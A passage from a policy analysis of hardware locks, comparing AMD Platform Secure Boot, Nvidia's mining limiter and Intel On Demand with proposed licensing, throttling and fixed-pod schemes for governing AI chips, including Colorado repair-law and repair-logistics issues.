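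The date limit would defeat many claims before a court reached these questions. The pairing ban applies to equipment "manufactured for the first time" and sold or used in Colorado after 1 January 2026. That phrase seems to refer to a model rather than to each unit. If so, a manufacturer could add a licence check to a 2024 accelerator through a firmware update without breaking the ban.

The duty to share tools covers more models, since it starts with equipment from July 2021, but it might not include a tool for removing a licence check. Manufacturers have to share what owners need for diagnosis, maintenance and repair, and renewing a licence is hard to describe as any of these. For tractors and powered wheelchairs, Colorado also requires manufacturers to supply whatever is needed to reset an electronic security lock disabled during a repair, but the legislature expressly excluded digital electronic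 equipment from that requirement.

A large owner would face another problem in court. In judging whether a practice affects the public, Colorado courts have considered how many customers it harms and how much bargaining power they have. A cloud company that negotiated a contract for 50,000 accelerators has far more bargaining power than a farmer or a phone owner. A refurbisher who buys a few hundred used chips would probably be a more sympathetic plaintiff. Customers who only rent computing time have no claim as owners because they own no equipment.

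### If federal law required the lock

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. If Congress required every advanced AI chip to stop working without a licence, a manufacturer could not obey both that rule and a Colorado ban on the same lock, so the state ban would be overridden. Colorado's law already avoids some conflicts of this kind. It doesn't require manufacturers to supply parts or tools in a way that violates federal law, and it doesn't authorise owners to alter equipment so that it no longer complies with federal rules.

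The Colorado ban might still apply to a lock that federal law permits but does not require. For example, if a federal rule required chips to report their location, a manufacturer might respond by pairing each accelerator with one server, even though it could meet the rule without blocking replacements. The result would depend on how much choice the rule left manufacturers and on whether a court thought the state law obstructed the federal rule's purpose. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating which state repair laws remain in force.

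An American requirement would not override European law. A manufacturer selling a locked server to a consumer in the EU would have to argue that complying with US law was a legitimate reason for impeding repair. This conflict would rarely arise for data centres, because the directive does not protect businesses that buy their own servers.

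## Locks already sold in server and graphics chips

Chipmakers have already sold chips with built-in locks to businesses and gamers, without any government requiring the locks. AMD's Platform Secure Boot can tie a server processor to one brand of machine. Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when their owners mined cryptocurrency, and Intel sold server processors with functions that stayed off until the owner paid for them. The table applies the five questions from the opening section to all three.

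| Question | AMD Platform Secure Boot | Nvidia's mining limiter | Intel On Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the lock identify? | The company that signed the machine's firmware | Ethereum mining | One processor, by its number |
| What does the device check? | The firmware's signature, against a record in the processor's fuses | Whether a program looks like Ethereum mining | The licence's signature and processor number |
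| Who holds the signing key? | The server maker or its supplier; AMD certifies the key | Nvidia, which controlled the drivers and firmware | Hardware makers working with Intel |
| What happens on failure? | The machine does not start | Mining runs at about half speed | The extra functions stay off |
| How can the owner get the lock released? | No release exists; the processor works only in machines that use the same key | No official way until Nvidia dropped the limit in October 2022 | Pay for an activation key |

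### How a processor becomes tied to one server maker

In 2018 ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, tried a low-end AMD EPYC server processor in a Dell machine. Afterwards the processor would not work in the site's other test machines, although the site could move EPYC processors freely between Supermicro and Tyan servers. The cause was Platform Secure Boot, which Dell had turned on.

The feature protects a server's start-up firmware, stored on a memory chip on the motherboard. This firmware runs before the operating system, so an attacker who alters it can plant code that remains after the owner reinstalls everything else. Ordinary secure boot may not catch this, because the altered firmware may be the program that does the checking. Cloudflare, an internet security company, said it put the first check in its servers' hardware for this reason.

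A small separate core inside the AMD processor starts first and checks the signature on the first part of the firmware while the main cores wait. If the signature is invalid, the main cores never start. Cloudflare tested this by replacing the signed firmware on a server with an older, unsigned version. The server would not boot, and the engineers had to reinstall the signed version through the server's management controller, a separate computer used for remote maintenance.

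AMD ships its processors unlocked, so a new one can start in any maker's compatible motherboard. The first time it runs in a machine with Platform Secure Boot turned on, the machine permanently burns fuses in the processor that record whose firmware to accept. AMD told ServeTheHome that the processor will then work only with motherboards that use the same signing key. But the lock ties the processor to a brand rather than to one machine, so a processor from a broken Dell server can still go into another Dell server.

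Server makers also have to plan for a lost or stolen key. For Cloudflare's servers, the hardware manufacturer created the signing key and AMD certified it. The processor's fuses include a four-bit key-version counter. Each new version uses up one bit, so the manufacturer can replace the key at most four times during the processor's life. An AI chip that recorded its licence issuer's key in fuses could face a similar limit.

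### Dell's reasons and the alternatives

ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* published Dell's explanation in 2020. Dell said firmware attacks were becoming more sophisticated, and it had turned on PSB to protect customers' data and systems. It acknowledged that a processor would then work only in another Dell PowerEdge server. But it thought this would affect few customers disposing of old equipment, and said it "wanted to err on the side of security".

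Cloudflare's decision to burn the fuses is good evidence that the security benefit is real. Cloudflare buys servers and does not sell them, so it had nothing to gain from a smaller market for used processors.

However, a company can get much of this protection without locking a part that people remove and resell. According to the firmware blogger mjg59, Intel's equivalent feature relies on the motherboard's chipset, whereas AMD's relies on the processor. An owner can therefore move an Intel processor to another maker's motherboard. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) told ServeTheHome that it burns fuses in its own management chip and leaves the AMD processors in its servers unlocked. Dell could have done something similar, though HPE's method may be less secure because its check depends on a chip outside the processor.

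Platform Secure Boot is also weaker against someone who can open the machine. *But can it run coreboot* (2024), a set of slides from the firmware company 3mdeb, noted that replacing a desktop computer's processor gets past the check because a new processor has no burned fuses. Lenovo's newer servers partly address this by reporting a warning if the feature is on but the processor's fuses are intact. Lenovo's help page for the warning, *FQXSFPU4073G*, tells the owner to put the original processor back.

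By January 2024 Dell was describing the feature differently, and its marketing sheet *Cybersecurity is in our DNA* (2024) summarised it as "Lock CPU to server to prevent swaps". This is misleading, because a locked processor works in other Dell servers and the fuses do not stop anyone from fitting a new processor. Klotz, in *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering*, gave theft prevention as the purpose, but AMD's own explanation mentions only attacks on firmware. The lock would be a poor defence against theft anyway. Unlike Activation Lock on an iPhone, it does not require anything that only the owner knows, so a thief who took the whole server could use it as it was.

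A buyer also cannot assume the protection works just because the processor supports it. *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024), by the security research company IOActive, found that various major vendors had failed to configure the feature correctly.

### What the fuses do to used processors

Businesses often resell processors separately from servers. ServeTheHome described customers who buy a server with a cheap processor, fit a better one from another seller and sell the original. Recyclers also remove processors from servers that large cloud companies discard, because those servers are often too unusual to work in an ordinary company's racks. A processor whose fuses have tied it to Dell is usable only by people with Dell machines.

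The lock isn't visible on the chip. A buyer whose machine won't start may think the processor is dead, and a reseller may not know which server it came from. Klotz pointed out that if the motherboard fails, the owner has to buy a replacement from the same maker to keep using the processor.

ServeTheHome expected the feature to create more electronic waste, while Dell pointed to its recycling services. Neither said how many working processors people had scrapped. A reader of ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen CPUs with AMD PSB the Video* thought the concern exaggerated. The reader had found only three eBay sales in North America over 90 days of one desktop processor from AMD's business range, compared with more than 100 of the ordinary version. But eBay data doesn't include bulk sales between recyclers and dealers, and a server processor is usually worth more than a desktop one.

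Dell disclosed Platform Secure Boot in a technical note about its earlier PowerEdge servers. ServeTheHome assumed that salespeople had also explained the lock to customers, but changed its mind after a 2020 review drew many surprised messages. Even HPE misstated its own practice, confirming that it used the same feature as Dell and then correcting itself after ServeTheHome had published the article.

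The practice spread after that. ServeTheHome asked Lenovo about it after a customer bought several Lenovo workstations and found their processors locked. Lenovo confirmed that it locked processors in its AMD servers, as the site reported in *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs*. ServeTheHome later found locked processors in Lenovo's small desktop computers too. By then, some sellers of used server processors had begun stating which ones were locked to Dell or Lenovo.

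ServeTheHome proposed letting owners release locked processors by permanently marking them as unsecured, perhaps by burning all their remaining fuses. A released processor would then work in any machine with Platform Secure Boot turned off. A reader of Klotz's article objected that a way to unpair processors would amount to a backdoor. Under ServeTheHome's scheme, secure servers would refuse marked processors, so the problem would be much less serious than if a released processor could go back into a secure server unnoticed. The site admitted that someone could still unknowingly buy an unsecured processor for a secure server, though a visible mark on the chip would help.

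Colorado's ban on parts pairing might not help owners. Platform Secure Boot checks who signed the firmware and does not need the processor's serial number, so a manufacturer could argue that this is not pairing as the law defines it, even though a working processor still fails in another company's server.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, gamers were competing with cryptocurrency miners for graphics cards. Miners earn cryptocurrency by running huge numbers of trial calculations, called hashes, and graphics cards were good at the ones Ethereum required. On 18 February, Nvidia announced that software for its new GeForce RTX 3060 card would detect specific attributes of Ethereum mining and cut the number of hashes per second by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*).

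It is hard to tell one kind of work from another on a chip that can run almost any program. Nvidia's announcement listed weather simulation, gene sequencing, deep learning and robotics among the uses people had found for its graphics chips. A detector can measure a program's arithmetic and how it moves data in memory, but not the user's purpose. It can slow down a program that isn't mining cryptocurrency, or miss one that is.

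Ethereum mining was relatively easy to detect. All miners had to get the same results from a published algorithm, or the network would reject their work, so they had limited freedom to disguise it. AI developers have far more freedom and change their models and code all the time. The matrix multiplications used in AI training are also common in scientific computing. Misidentifying a workload would also do more harm if the lock stopped the chip instead of slowing it down. Petrie's cycle-counting licence would avoid the need to tell workloads apart.

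Nvidia had trouble keeping the limit in place. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, the company said at launch that the limit involved more than the driver, the software that lets a computer use the card. But in mid-March 2021 Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit on some RTX 3060s. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that a later driver restored the limit. A company can't recall copies of a driver that people have already downloaded.

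In May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). Its partners labelled them "LHR", for "Lite Hash Rate", in shop listings and on the boxes. Cards people already owned kept their full speed. This was fairer than HP's treatment of printer owners, some of whom lost the use of their cartridges after an update.

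Miners partly defeated the limit in August 2021, reaching about 70% of full speed, and a complete bypass followed in May 2022. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported that an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 million hashes per second, up from 85 to 88 million. Some users of other models reported mixed results. Earlier in 2022, a criminal group called Lapsus$ had threatened to publish a bypass unless Nvidia met its demands. Some programs that claimed to remove the limit contained malware.

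The limit therefore worked fully for about six months and was completely defeated after little more than a year. Most of the attackers wanted more income from graphics cards they could buy in shops. An organisation with thousands of smuggled AI chips would have far more money at stake. Still, the defeat is weak evidence against a well-designed licence check, because Nvidia's limiter had to recognise mining as well as resist tampering.

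KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reported that the limit was missing from the drivers Nvidia released in October 2022. Nvidia did not mention the change in its release notes. Ethereum had stopped using mining the month before, so the limit no longer had much purpose. Because the limit was largely in software, Nvidia could unlock every affected card with an update, which AMD and Dell cannot do for a processor with burned fuses.

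### Whether the limiter changed who bought the cards

Nvidia said it believed the limit would get more cards to gamers at better prices, but neither announcement gave sales figures. The limit made each new card less valuable to Ethereum miners, at least until the first bypass, so it probably discouraged some purchases. It's hard to say how many, because miners could still buy older cards and their income depended heavily on the price of Ethereum.

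The limit did not end the shortage. When the complete bypass appeared a year later, PC Gamer wrote that some gamers were still waiting for a chance to buy a current card. It also noted that mining had become less profitable, which would have discouraged miners even without the limit.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason for the limit. On the day it announced the limiter, it introduced CMP, a separate line of mining cards that could not display graphics. Wuebbling described them as optimised for mining performance and efficiency. But AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* found that Nvidia's gaming cards were generally much more efficient. The fastest mining card, the 90HX, computed 0.27 million hashes per second per watt, while the RTX 3080 computed 0.44 million.

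Halving the RTX 3080's speed at the same power would reduce its figure to 0.22 million, slightly below the 90HX. The limiter therefore made Nvidia's mining cards a more reasonable purchase. Mining cards are also useless to gamers, so they can't compete with Nvidia's new gaming cards when miners resell them. Nvidia may still have been sincere about helping gamers, since the limit could help both gamers and Nvidia's sales.

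### A contract clause instead of a lock

Nvidia has also restricted its consumer cards without a technical lock. In late 2017 it changed the licence agreement for its GeForce drivers to forbid their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Owners need the driver to get normal performance from the cards, so in practice the clause restricted the cards too.

Nvidia said it had not designed these cards to run around the clock in crowded racks, and that it did not intend to stop researchers from using them on a smaller scale. It also charged several times as much for its data-centre cards, so it had a strong commercial reason to stop cloud companies from buying the cheaper ones. The exception for blockchain suggests heat and continuous use were not the whole explanation, because mining also keeps cards running hard all day.

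A GeForce card works just as well in a data centre whether or not its owner is breaking the agreement. To enforce the clause, Nvidia has to find out about the violation and then complain, sue or refuse future business. This is practical against a cloud company that advertises GeForce servers and wants to buy more chips from Nvidia, but much less so against a small firm that keeps quiet about its use or a smuggler in a country where Nvidia could not easily sue.

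The legal position differs from that in the Lexmark patent case because Nvidia licenses the driver instead of selling it, and so can set conditions on its use. A court might still refuse to enforce a particular condition. An owner wrongly accused of breaking the agreement can at least keep using the card during the dispute, which would be impossible if a lock had disabled it.

### Intel's pay-to-activate processors

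Intel On Demand was the closest of these products to the AI chip licence that Petrie described, because a processor's functions depended on a signed licence made for that processor. Intel first called it Software Defined Silicon and offered it with its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors in 2023. Some models contained accelerators (circuits for jobs such as encryption, compression and database searches) that stayed off until the customer paid. Customers could pay a one-time fee for permanent activation or pay based on use.

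Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* describes the one-time process for activating a function on a Lenovo server. The owner orders the function, receives an authorisation code by email, and reads the processor's inventory number from the server. The owner then enters both on a Lenovo website, along with the server's model and serial number, and downloads an activation key. The function becomes active after the owner installs the key and turns the server off and on again.

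The processor itself checks the licence. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2022), the owner's software gives the processor a certificate for authenticating licences, then the licence. If the licence is authentic, the hardware changes the processor's configuration. According to Intel's technical documents (2022), each licence contains the processor's inventory number, and the processor keeps a count of licences that only goes up. A separate meter records how long the processor has been on and how much the customer has used each paid function, in one-second units by default. The processor also supports attestation of the stored licence and meter data.

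A commercial product therefore already had much of what a chip licence would need. But a missing On Demand licence left the rest of the processor working, so an error or a refusal did far less harm than it would if the whole chip stopped. A one-time activation also needed no renewal. The memory that stores Intel's licences can be updated only a limited number of times, and Intel's documents describe warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% of that limit. A chip that needed a new licence every week for years would need storage that could take that many updates.

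Replacing a broken processor was also more complicated. Under Lenovo's instructions, the owner reads the old processor's inventory number before removing it, then uses the website to transfer the paid functions to the new one. If the old processor is completely dead, the owner presumably needs an earlier record of the number. The owner depends on Lenovo keeping the website running, much as iPhone owners depend on Apple's calibration servers.

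### Why On Demand failed to catch on

Intel said customers wanted to spread their costs and pay for functions only when they needed them. Paying later could suit a company unsure whether its software would ever use an accelerator. The arrangement also let Intel make fewer versions of each processor. But ServeTheHome's *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward* pointed out that Intel had not lowered the price of the processors to make up for the missing functions, and concluded that Intel aimed to earn more from each customer.

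Other reactions were harsher. An editorial by the semiconductor research company TechInsights, *It’s On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*, compared the scheme to BMW's attempt to charge drivers for heated seats already installed in their cars. TechRadar reported that cloud companies refused to pay for functions their processors already contained. Intel might have expected this reaction, since it had tried something similar around 2010. According to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, buyers of the Pentium G6950, an inexpensive desktop processor, could pay for an upgrade through the Intel Upgrade Service.

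The lack of demand may have had causes besides resentment. Programmers had to adapt their software to use the accelerators, and they had less reason to do so if many customers had not activated them. ServeTheHome also noted that customers could buy separate cards for some of the same work, or choose AMD processors. On Demand might have done better if the functions had been essential. A company can do without an encryption accelerator, but it has little choice about paying for a licence if its AI chips will stop working without one.

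Intel appears to have stopped developing the programme, though it has not announced an end to it. TechSpot reported that Intel archived the programme's public software repository on 10 November 2025 and removed many related pages from its website. HotHardware noted that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have On Demand, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* concluded that Intel had abandoned it. An Intel support page last reviewed in February 2026 still lists On Demand accelerators for fifth-generation Xeons, so some existing owners may still be able to buy them.

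These reports blame the programme's failure on customers and do not suggest that anyone broke the lock. This is only weak evidence that the lock was secure, because if few customers wanted the paid functions, attackers had little reason to spend time getting them for free.

Owners who paid for permanent activation should keep their functions, because the licence is stored in the processor. They could still lose those functions if the processor fails after the transfer service closes. Wccftech's *Intel Announces Discontinuation Period For 12th Generation Alder Lake And Sapphire Rapids* reports that Intel has begun discontinuing the fourth-generation Xeons, so more of these owners will soon look for used replacements.

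## How an AI chip that needs a licence would work

An AI chip without a licence would lose most or all of its computing power, unlike a Xeon processor without an Intel On Demand licence. This makes it much more important how long a licence lasts and what the owner must do after a power cut or a repair.

### Petrie's 2024 design, step by step

Researchers call this kind of scheme offline licensing because the chip checks a stored licence itself, without a network connection. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip would go through these steps:

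1. It starts up and checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware and that the version is recent enough.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence.
3. It checks that the licence has the right device number, a licence number higher than any it has used before, a sensible allowance and a valid signature from the regulator.
4. If no licence passes, it sends an error message asking for one and refuses to compute.
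5. If a licence passes, it permanently records the licence number, then adds the allowance to a meter.
6. It works normally while the meter counts down with each clock cycle.
7. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and returns to step 2.

If the power failed during step 5, just after the chip recorded the licence, the owner would lose that licence. If step 5 ran in the opposite order, a power failure could leave a used licence looking new.

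Petrie wanted chips to store several licences so that they could switch between them without interrupting work. This is especially important in training, where many chips work in step. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster of 504 GPUs (the most common type of AI accelerator), notes that because of this tight synchronisation, one GPU's failure can interrupt a whole job. A chip that stopped for lack of a licence would presumably interrupt the job too.

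The meter counts clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them, and because they closely track how long the chip has been in use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists alternatives, including energy use, arithmetic operations and the amount of data sent to memory or to other chips. These would track the chip's work more closely, because the clock keeps running while the chip waits for data. Under a cycle count, an owner with inefficient software would use up licences as fast as one who got far more done.

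### How long a licence lasts

Petrie's sample licence of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles would last about 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, or about 9.6 days at 1.2 billion.

A chip in constant use at the higher speed would need about 268 such licences over five years. If it recorded each one by burning a fuse, it would need 268 spare fuse bits, which may be more than an existing chip has. A chip with 100 spare bits could use only 100 of these licences, which would last less than two years. To cover five years with 100 bits, each licence would have to allow 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or about 18 days of use. With ten bits, each would have to last six months.

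Longer licences weaken the lock. When an issuer discovers that someone has smuggled a chip and stops renewing its licence, the chip can keep running until the current allowance is gone, and longer if the smuggler has stored unused licences. The number of spare fuses therefore limits how quickly a regulator could stop a chip.

Switching the chip off also wastes licences, because in this design the chip loses any unused allowance. If an owner shut a chip down once a month for maintenance, one 18-day licence would run out partway through the month and the chip would lose the rest of the second at shutdown. At two licences a month, the 100 fuse bits would be gone after 50 months, ten months short of the five years.

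Petrie described a way to avoid fuses. Each time the chip started, it would generate a request containing random data, and the regulator would sign that request. An old approval would not match a new request, so the chip would not need a permanent record of the licences it had used. However, the owner could no longer restart a chip without a new approval from the regulator.

### The security properties the design needs

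Petrie rated the hardware features that offline licensing would rely on:

| Property | Why the licence depends on it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | The chip must run firmware that contains the licence check | High |
| Memory that an owner cannot easily alter | The chip must remember its device number and the licences it has used | High, unless the chip requests approval at every start |
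| Attestation of firmware version and licence use | The regulator needs evidence that the owner has updated the chip and is not saving up licences | Medium |
| More than one usage meter | Readings that disagree may reveal tampering | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Inspectors can see interference, or the chip can disable itself | Medium |

Nvidia's product brief for one version of its H100 chip describes firmware verification and rollback protection. Petrie inferred that the H100 had all the features rated "high", because rollback protection needs secure memory. Petrie could not tell how much of that memory was free.

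Some of these protections could hurt honest owners. The meters can deter tampering only if a mismatch is penalised, and Petrie suggested that the chip could discard its remaining allowance. An owner whose chip had a faulty meter would then lose up to 18 days of use.

The firmware design cannot fully withstand physical tampering with the chip. Petrie thought such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on the thousands of chips a large AI developer would need.

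### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie's 2025 design would spread thousands of checking circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block would also do a simple but essential job, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of the data's address, and would do it only with approval. Someone who wanted to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

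Each block generates a random number, called a nonce, to get an allowance after the power comes on or to renew one. The chip passes the nonce to the licence issuer, probably through the owner. The issuer signs an approval that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance and then subtracts one for each operation it performs.

Each nonce is 128 bits long, so a repeat is extremely unlikely. Petrie put the chance of a new nonce matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use roughly that many nonces in five years if they renewed their licences twice a day.

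These circuits would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allowed 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Their share of the chip's area may differ somewhat because the blocks also need wiring, and Petrie acknowledged that fitting in thousands of them could complicate the layout.

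Reliability may be a bigger problem than area. If a chip works only when all 10,000 blocks work, and each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips will fail because of their locks. Petrie recognised that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use, but expected the industry's normal methods for testing circuit designs to reduce the risk.

An owner could not stockpile licences under this design, because nobody can sign an approval until the block has generated its nonce. Anyone delivering approvals by hand in an emergency would first have to carry the nonces out of the data centre. Petrie estimated about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data per chip, which is roughly what 1,000 blocks would produce at 16 bytes each. 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. Either amount is small, but operators who keep a data centre off all networks for security may object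 to regularly exporting random-looking numbers.

A power failure would be more disruptive than under the 2024 design, in which a chip could restart from a stored licence. A data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would need a billion new approvals before it was fully working again. An issuer that signed 100,000 approvals a second would take nearly three hours to provide them.

The chip's wiring would contain the issuer's public key, so a later firmware update could not change the issuer, whether the update came from a thief or from a government with good reasons to replace the original. Petrie also suggested putting several kinds of block on each chip, including some that don't use random numbers or public-key signatures, so that one flaw would not defeat them all. Blocks without random numbers would keep a permanent count of licences. For daily licences over five years,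 each of these blocks would need about 2,000 bits of one-time memory, at least several times the total Petrie thought an existing chip might have to spare.

### A chip that slows down instead of stopping

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published two relevant proposals in January 2024. One was a form of offline licensing. According to Ansari, a chip whose licence had expired would run at 1% of its normal performance.

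At that speed, a calculation that normally takes an hour would take just over four days. Nobody could train a large model in reasonable time on a few such chips, but an owner could still test them and perhaps save unfinished work. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could limit one capability, such as memory transfers, and leave others alone. If the chip slowed only its arithmetic, the owner could copy unfinished work off it at nearly normal speed.

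Throttling a chip when its licence expires, instead of shutting it off, makes an issuer's mistake less harmful, but it also leaves a smuggler with some computing power. In principle, 100,000 chips throttled to 1% have as much computing power as 1,000 normal ones, though the smuggler would have to house and power all of them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would allow either throttling or a complete shut-off. Throttling seems the better default when most expired licences are likely to belong to honest owners with a broken connection.

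### The fixed set, the closest relative of parts pairing

RAND's other proposal, the "fixed set", would restrict which chips can work together. A manufacturer would group chips into pods and authorise each chip to exchange data at full speed only with the others in its pod. Connections to chips outside the pod would be very slow. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so small pods would make such training difficult while still allowing smaller jobs.

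Ansari traces one version to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. That version would have limited each connection outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second. This is less than 2% of the speed of a fast data-centre link, which carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stricter version that uses networking equipment instead of the chips. A physical switch would set the connection to either 1 megabit or 400 gigabits a second, and inspectors could see its position. Loading a one-terabyte model would take 93 days at the slow setting and 20 seconds at the fast one. Operators could therefore use the fast setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours, to load a model.

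A fixed set of chips would work much like a paired iPhone screen. The pod would check whether each chip was an authorised member, and a working chip of the same model from another pod would fail. That chip could still compute by itself, just as an unapproved iPhone screen still lights up, but it could not do the job it was bought for.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, which would probably make repairs easier. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many other chips it could communicate with, and only a trusted body could change that limit. As described, this would let a genuine replacement join without new approval as long as the total stayed under the cap. A government that wants to prevent very large clusters mainly needs to know how many chips are connected, not which ones, whereas Apple could not have achieved the aims of its pairing by counting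 parts.

Counting the chips in a cluster is hard because a network card or switch receives information only about the devices directly connected to it. Management software can show the whole cluster, but data centres use products from many suppliers, and software that owners control may be too easy to alter. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips and limiting the supply of decryption keys to control how many chips can communicate. The H100 can already encrypt some of its connections, but not the fast direct links between chips. Encryption would also help owners by protecting their models from theft.

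Restricting connections may become less useful as developers learn to train models with less communication between chips. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the likely near-term benefits of fixed sets as modest and their long-term value as increasingly questionable. Offline licensing doesn't have this weakness, because an unlicensed chip can't contribute much to training, wherever it is.

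### Replacing a broken chip in a group of 256

AI chips fail often enough that a pod would need routine repairs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), from Meta, reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day during a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. It attributes 31.7% of them to faults in the GPUs, mostly in their memory.

Many interruptions don't require a repair. In two studies cited by *Leto* (2026), restarting the job on the same hardware was enough after 22.7% of interruptions across 19 large training jobs at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, and after 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The table applies these figures to a pod of 256 chips, with eight in each server.

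| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in the pod | 256 ÷ 8 | 32 |
| Interruptions a year | 32 × 2.3 ÷ 1,000 × 365 | 27 |
| Interruptions from GPU faults | 31.7% of 27 | 8.5 |
| GPU faults that a restart does not fix, low estimate | 27% of 8.5 | 2.3 |
| GPU faults that a restart does not fix, high estimate | 77.3% of 8.5 | 6.6 |

The pod would therefore have about two to seven GPU faults a year that might need a new chip. This estimate is rough because resetting a chip fixes some of these faults, and the two restart figures cover all kinds of failure, not only those in GPUs. Other evidence suggests a similar overall failure rate. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or about 45 a year for 256 chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that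 many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

The amount of work lost while waiting for approval depends mainly on whether the pod can keep running with one server switched off. If each of seven replacements a year takes four days to approve, as long as Jared Wilson waited for a working combine, a pod that has to stop completely loses 28 days a year. If the owner can switch off only the affected server and keep the other 31 running, the pod loses the equivalent of less than one day of its full work. An owner could also ask the manufacturer to authorise a spare server from the start, which would add about 3% to the number of chips.

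A slow approval process could also discourage good maintenance. The Meta paper reports that faulty GPU computation fell from the leading cause of interruptions to the fourth, partly because engineers aggressively isolated malfunctioning GPUs. Owners would be more reluctant to remove a suspect chip if they needed permission to replace it.

O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of broken chips in a pod as an open research question. The published proposals do not settle who would approve each replacement. The manufacturer could do it, as Apple did for iPhone screens, or a regulator could. A data centre with 100,000 chips might need about two to seven approvals a day, so the regulator would need an automated system or staff on call. Owners could also approve replacements themselves with a tool that recorded each one, much as farmers will be able to install Deere's files without a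 dealer.

Whoever approves a replacement will want to know that the old chip is out of use, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as broken and gradually build a second pod. A working chip could sign an attestation that it has been removed, but a dead one cannot, so the owner might have to return the dead chip to the manufacturer or let an inspector see it destroyed. This would add little work for an owner with a warranty, since the manufacturer may want the faulty chip back anyway.

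Replacing a chip would be simpler under Petrie's designs because neither ties the chip to the parts around it. The new chip would need its own licence, but an issuer that already knew the owner could approve it in the normal way.

### Why locks rarely check what a chip is computing

Petrie's licences and RAND's 1% limit control whether a chip runs at a useful speed, while the fixed set controls which other chips it can work with. None of these methods requires information about what the chip is computing.

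Ansari reports that software classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. That would still produce many false alarms if training were uncommon. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It will correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others, so 84% of its alarms will be false. A cloud company can investigate an alarm before acting, but a chip that halted automatically would also stop the 495 wrongly flagged jobs. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against people who disguise their work.

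Even if a chip could recognise training perfectly, that would not be enough, because most training is legal. A government might forbid only runs above a certain size, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. If a run of that size were spread over 100,000 chips, each would do 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which takes about a month at 400 trillion operations a second. One chip's activity over that month would not reveal whether it had contributed to one enormous model or to hundreds of small ones. To find out, someone would have to combine reliable records from all the chips.

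Some rules would depend on details that do not show up in power use or network traffic, such as whether the training data included material useful for building weapons. Checking those details requires some access to the customer's data, or a trusted program that inspects the data and reports only the result. Ansari cites an assessment that such verification is not yet possible without directly observing the customer's code or data.

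A lock could also check the chip's workload, using the sealed extra processor that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that officials be able to change the processor's rules without new hardware, and that nobody be able to bypass its checks without making the device permanently inoperable. The second requirement would be risky for repairers, because an honest technician who opened the enclosure might also destroy the chip.

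Approving permitted work could be easier than recognising forbidden work. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests that future licences might allow a chip to run only particular models or approved workloads. The chip would then check each program against an approved list, without having to determine what the program was for. *WADJET* (2026) deals with authorising whole jobs on accelerators built with FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. This approach might suit a company that runs the same finished model for months. It would seriously burden researchers who change their programs several times a day, and it would let the licence issuer control what they could develop as well as whether they could use their chips.

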